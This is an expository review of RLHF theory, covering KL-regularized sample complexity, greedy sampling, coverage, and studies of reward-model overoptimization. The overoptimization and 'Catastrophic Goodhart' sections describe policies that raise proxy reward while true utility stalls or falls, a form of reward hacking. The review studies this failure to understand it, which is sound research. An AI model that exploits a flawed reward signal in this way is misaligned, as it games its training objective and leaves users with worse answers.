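The bonus requires a search for the candidate rewards that differ most on each response, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the learner doesn't need the bonus. In each round, their algorithm samples one response from the Gibbs policy of the current estimate and another from the reference policy, then refits the estimate after a person chooses between them. They obtain logarithmic regret online and a 1/ε rate offline, without optimism or pessimism. Their results also cover circular preferences.

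Greedy sampling works because the Gibbs policy keeps sampling every response the reference policy can give. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times as often as the reference policy does. An ordinary greedy learner, by contrast, may drop a response after a few unlucky ratings and never try it again.

When η is large, however, "never stops" can mean very rarely. Wu and colleagues' main online theorem for general preferences has a factor of e^η. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, trace the full proof and find terms as large as η³e^(9η). They reduce this factor to ηe^η, and also prove a second kind of bound, without the eluder dimension. For ratings, it is

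ηe^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ)

Their argument uses the fact that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities that any two Gibbs policies assign to a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). The squared error under π_s is therefore at most e^(2η) times the squared error under each earlier policy. Averaging over the t − 1 earlier rounds gives an error of order e^(2η)/t, ignoring logarithms. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives log T.

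At η = 1 and T = 10,000, e^(2η)·log T is about 68, so the greedy bound is better for any class with an eluder dimension above 68. At η = 10 and the same T, the eluder dimension would have to exceed four billion. Wang and colleagues see the same pattern in a simulation with three contexts, three actions and five candidate rewards. Greedy sampling has much lower regret at small and moderate η, but using the bonus gives lower regret at large η.

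The exponential factor may come partly from the proof, which assumes the worst possible mismatch between policies in every round. But a better proof probably couldn't remove it entirely. In Xie and colleagues' two-response example, online DPO without a bonus stalls for a number of rounds exponential in η, and a greedy learner has the same problem.

With a bonus, the dependence on η is only linear. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji and colleagues analyze the optimistic algorithm for K actions with separate rewards. They prove an upper bound of order ηK·(log T)² and a lower bound of order ηK·log T, so the algorithm's regret is within a factor of order log T of the best possible. Under a weak penalty, the regret is of order √(KT), regardless of η. This regime can last a long time. With η = 10 and K = 10, and ignoring constants, the logarithmic upper bound drops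 below √(KT) only after about 100 million rounds.

The main bounds below omit constants, the reward scale and the failure probability δ. The offline and two-stage bounds are on sample size, and the online bounds are on total regret.

| Setting | Method | Coverage needed | Rate | Dependence on η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of sampling | Two-stage sampling, Zhao and colleagues | D², as an added term | 1/ε | η/ε + η²D² |
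| Fixed dataset | Plain estimate, Zhao and colleagues | KL ball, as a factor | 1/ε | η |
| Fixed dataset | Pessimism, Zhao and colleagues | Best policy only, as a factor | 1/ε | η |
| Fixed dataset, separate rewards | Pessimism, Ji and colleagues | Best policy only, as a factor | 1/ε (strong penalty), 1/ε² (weak) | η (strong), none (weak) |
| Online | Bonus, Zhao and colleagues | None | d·log(NT) | η |
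| Online, Bradley–Terry comparisons | Greedy, Wu and colleagues | None | d·log(NT) | ηe^(2η) |
| Online | Greedy, Wang and colleagues | None | log T·log(NT) | ηe^(2η) |
| Online, separate rewards | Bonus, Ji and colleagues | None | K·(log T)² (strong penalty), √(KT) (weak) | η (strong), none (weak) |

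## What does the result imply for KL penalties in alignment?

Every rate in the table above measures how close the learner comes to the best penalized policy, π*, which depends on η. A stronger penalty moves π* towards the reference policy, so the learner needs fewer samples partly because its target is easier to reach.

The earlier two-response example has rewards of 1 and 0 and an evenly split reference policy. At η = 0.08, π* gives the better response only 52% of the time, and the untrained reference policy already has a gap of 0.01. A learner aiming for ε = 0.01 can therefore return the reference policy without collecting any ratings, and its answers don't improve. For any rewards between 0 and B, the reference policy's gap is at most ηB²/8.

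### The price in plain reward

Users of a model care about how good its answers are, and the penalty is no part of that. To convert the guarantee into plain reward, let a* be the best response to a prompt. A policy that always gives a* has a divergence of log(1/π0(a*)) from the reference policy, so its penalized score is R*(a*) − log(1/π0(a*))/η. The best penalized policy scores at least as much, and its reward is at least its score. Therefore

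R*(a*) − E_π*[R*] ≤ log(1/π0(a*))/η

A learned policy with a gap of ε falls short by at most ε more.

To guarantee in this way that the penalty lowers the reward by at most ε, η must be log(1/π0(a*))/ε. The second-stage sample size η/ε then becomes log(1/π0(a*))/ε², which has the old 1/ε² rate. If the reference policy gives a* one time in 1,000 and ε = 0.01, η is about 690 and η/ε about 69,000, while 1/ε² is only 10,000. With D² = 20, the first-stage term η²D² is about 9.5 million, and it also grows like 1/ε². The theorem therefore does not reduce the number of samples needed for plain reward maximization.

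The conversion assumes the worst case, and a much smaller η is enough when one response is clearly best. If a* has a reward of 1 and every other response has 0, η = 11.5 brings the shortfall down to 0.01. If a* is better by only 0.012, reaching the same shortfall takes an η of about 440. Ordinary bandit learners also benefit when one action is clearly best. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the fast rate under a KL penalty with the rate 1/(Δε) for bandits whose best action leads by Δ.

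### The case for practical relevance

The theorem is most useful to someone who wants the penalty for other reasons, perhaps because the reward model is unreliable or the reference model has abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In that case, the penalized score is a sensible goal, and η is fixed in advance.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) treat β = 0.05 as standard for DPO, which corresponds to η = 20. The lower bound then switches to the fast rate at gaps of about 0.05. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward difference of 0.05 moves the win rate from 50% to about 51%, so at this setting the fast rate applies to quite small improvements.

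Zhao and colleagues write that their bounds validate the "empirical advantage of KL-regularization". They also suggest that the single extra round of labelling in two-stage sampling may be enough in practice, which would let reward-model training and policy training proceed largely separately. This is plausible and easy to test by comparing one round of labelling with two under the same total labelling budget.

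The claim about empirical advantage has less support. RLHF may need few labels because the base model already gives good answers fairly often, or because people's preferences depend on a few simple features. Either would reduce the number of labels needed, with or without a KL penalty.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the base model, η and the number of labels independently. If the theorem explains the savings, the penalized gap should start to fall like 1/n at a sample size that grows with η. If the base model explains them, a weaker base model should need more labels at every η, and training without the penalty should reach about the same plain reward from the same labels. The experiment needs a known true reward, which human judgements can't supply.

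### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this problem by letting a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve

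gold score = d·(a − b·log d), with d = √KL

fitted well, where a and b depend on the proxy. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. It only made the score level off sooner, much like stopping training early. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

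None of this contradicts the theorem, because Gao and colleagues hold the labels fixed and track plain reward as optimization continues, while the theorem describes how the penalized gap shrinks as labels accumulate. Their proxies are also smaller than the gold model, so realizability probably fails. But the finding weakens the practical case for an explicit penalty. If early stopping gets the same gold score from the same labels, the benefit may come from staying near the reference policy, and the penalty is only one way to do that.

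The same curve fits methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces the gold score with GPT-4's judgements and finds that the curve has half the error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

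σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a learner has no information about the rest. The most it can do is pick the best relevant response it has seen, and the maximum of k normal variables grows only like √(2·log k).

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounts for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M accounts for 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern also holds for an approximate Gibbs policy, which they computed by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt.

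Such slow growth is compatible with a 1/ε rate. In this model, there are always better responses to find, so the attainable reward keeps rising with the data, whereas Zhao and colleagues fix the target by fixing η and the class of rewards. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow like log(pM). A developer who instead kept η fixed while collecting more labels would approach π* quickly but miss out on reward that the extra labels could support.

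### When the feedback itself is wrong

The theorem assumes that the reward behind the labels is the true one. Suppose instead that people judge by V + b, where V is the reward the developer wants and b is a bias of absolute value at most δ. With unlimited labels, the learner reaches the Gibbs policy of V + b. By the variance formula from the proof, its gap with respect to V is at most ηδ²/2. For δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 at η = 20 and 0.025 at η = 5. The bound stays the same however many labels are collected, but a stronger penalty (smaller η) lowers it.

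A bias without a fixed limit can be much more harmful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed reward errors, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. They prove that with such errors, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while their true utility stays near the base model's.

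For example, suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so an error above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015, and users would almost never see the difference.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes true utility grow without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards looked roughly normal in most tests, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search also failed to find a way to raise the reward much with little KL divergence. Producing the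 best string it found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by 0.026. These results are reassuring about those two models, but a reward can be light-tailed without its error being independent of utility.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the heavy-tailed case by assuming rewards between 0 and B. Raising the average reward by g then requires a KL divergence of at least 2(g/B)², so a negligible divergence can't produce a large gain. Clipping the reward model's outputs gives the same protection, although the factor e^B means that a high limit requires many more comparisons.

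### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak even when the reward class contains the true reward and the labelers are honest. They consider a fixed dataset and aim to maximize reward without a KL term. Their remedy, χPO, changes one line of DPO to penalize the chi-squared divergence as well as KL.

They illustrate the problem with one prompt and four responses. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs. One of them has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The fourth response has reward 0. With constant probability, the dataset contains neither rare response, and the learner may then choose a reward function that gives the 1 to the wrong one.

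With n = 1,000 and η = 20, the Gibbs policy for the wrong reward gives the bad rare response about 96% of the time, and its true reward is about 0.02. Under the mixed penalty with the same β, the policy gives that response about 0.5% of the time, and its true reward is almost 0.5. The mixed penalty works better because it lets a policy give a response at most on the order of ηB times as often as the reference policy does, while the KL penalty alone allows a factor of order e^(ηB). A stronger KL penalty also helps in this example. At η = 7, the policy gives the safe response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that no choice of β makes DPO competitive in general.

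The theorem gives no guarantee here, because D² is 1,000 and the first stage alone would need on the order of η²D² = 400,000 labels. χPO has a different kind of guarantee. It comes within ε of the plain reward of any chosen policy, given a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² and to how poorly the data cover that policy. It therefore protects against poor coverage but does not improve on the 1/ε² rate.

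Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Training epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
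| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the best setting for each method, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and small β. Some of this is expected, because χPO adds a second penalty, so the same β restrains it more.

### The cost of sampling

The theorem counts labels but not the draws from the model that a planning oracle would need. Foster and colleagues count both. They study policies whose log-probabilities, relative to the reference policy, are linear in d features, in a setting where an algorithm can learn about responses only by sampling them.

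In this setting, good coverage isn't necessary for using few labels, but it is necessary for using little computation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough features, any algorithm that labels only a small fraction of the possible responses needs at least on the order of

min(C^π*, e^(η/2))

draws on some problems. Here C^π* is the single-policy coverage coefficient. The proof hides one good response that the reference policy rarely gives. The learner must either search through an exponential number of parameter settings or keep sampling until the response turns up. At η = 20, e^(η/2) is about 22,000.

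Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws more responses from the reference policy so that it needs fewer labels. It samples many pairs of responses and requests labels only for pairs whose features differ from those already labelled. It then alternates between refitting the reward and sampling from a modified Gibbs policy, which ignores the reward estimate wherever the labelled pairs provide too little information. For small ε, it needs about d²η/ε labels, ignoring logarithms, and this number does not depend on a coverage coefficient.

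However, the number of draws can reach C^π*·η² times the square of the number of labels. With d = 10, η = 20, ε = 0.01 and C^π* = 1,000, that means 200,000 labels and more than 10¹⁶ draws. Foster and colleagues leave open how far a better algorithm could reduce the number of draws.

Changing the training loss doesn't remove the difficulty. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that no algorithm that explores only with policies from the linear class can be efficient in both labels and computation. This rules out an efficient version of Xie and colleagues' exploration bonus for such policies. Exploring token by token can help a great deal, because a policy that at most doubles each token's probability can still make a response of H tokens 2^H times as likely. But this requires the best policy to have a simple form at every token, which linear rewards for whole responses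 don't guarantee.

### Training with and without the penalty

Developers of reasoning models disagree about the KL penalty. Among recipes from 2025, DAPO and Magistral drop it, while ProRL keeps it. Dropping it amounts to making η infinite, so the 1/ε guarantee no longer applies. Losing the guarantee may matter little where a program can check answers to mathematics or coding problems, since labels are then often easier to obtain than human judgements. However, Foster and colleagues point out that running code or a proof checker can take a lot of computation.

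Many reasons for using KL in training concern optimization, which the theorem doesn't address. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This keeps training stable but doesn't tie the policy to a fixed reference. Zhao and colleagues' proof assumes an exact optimum after every fit, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would stabilize a long run or stop the model from drifting. Gao and colleagues set the explicit penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning runs and relied on PPO's limit alone. The limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.
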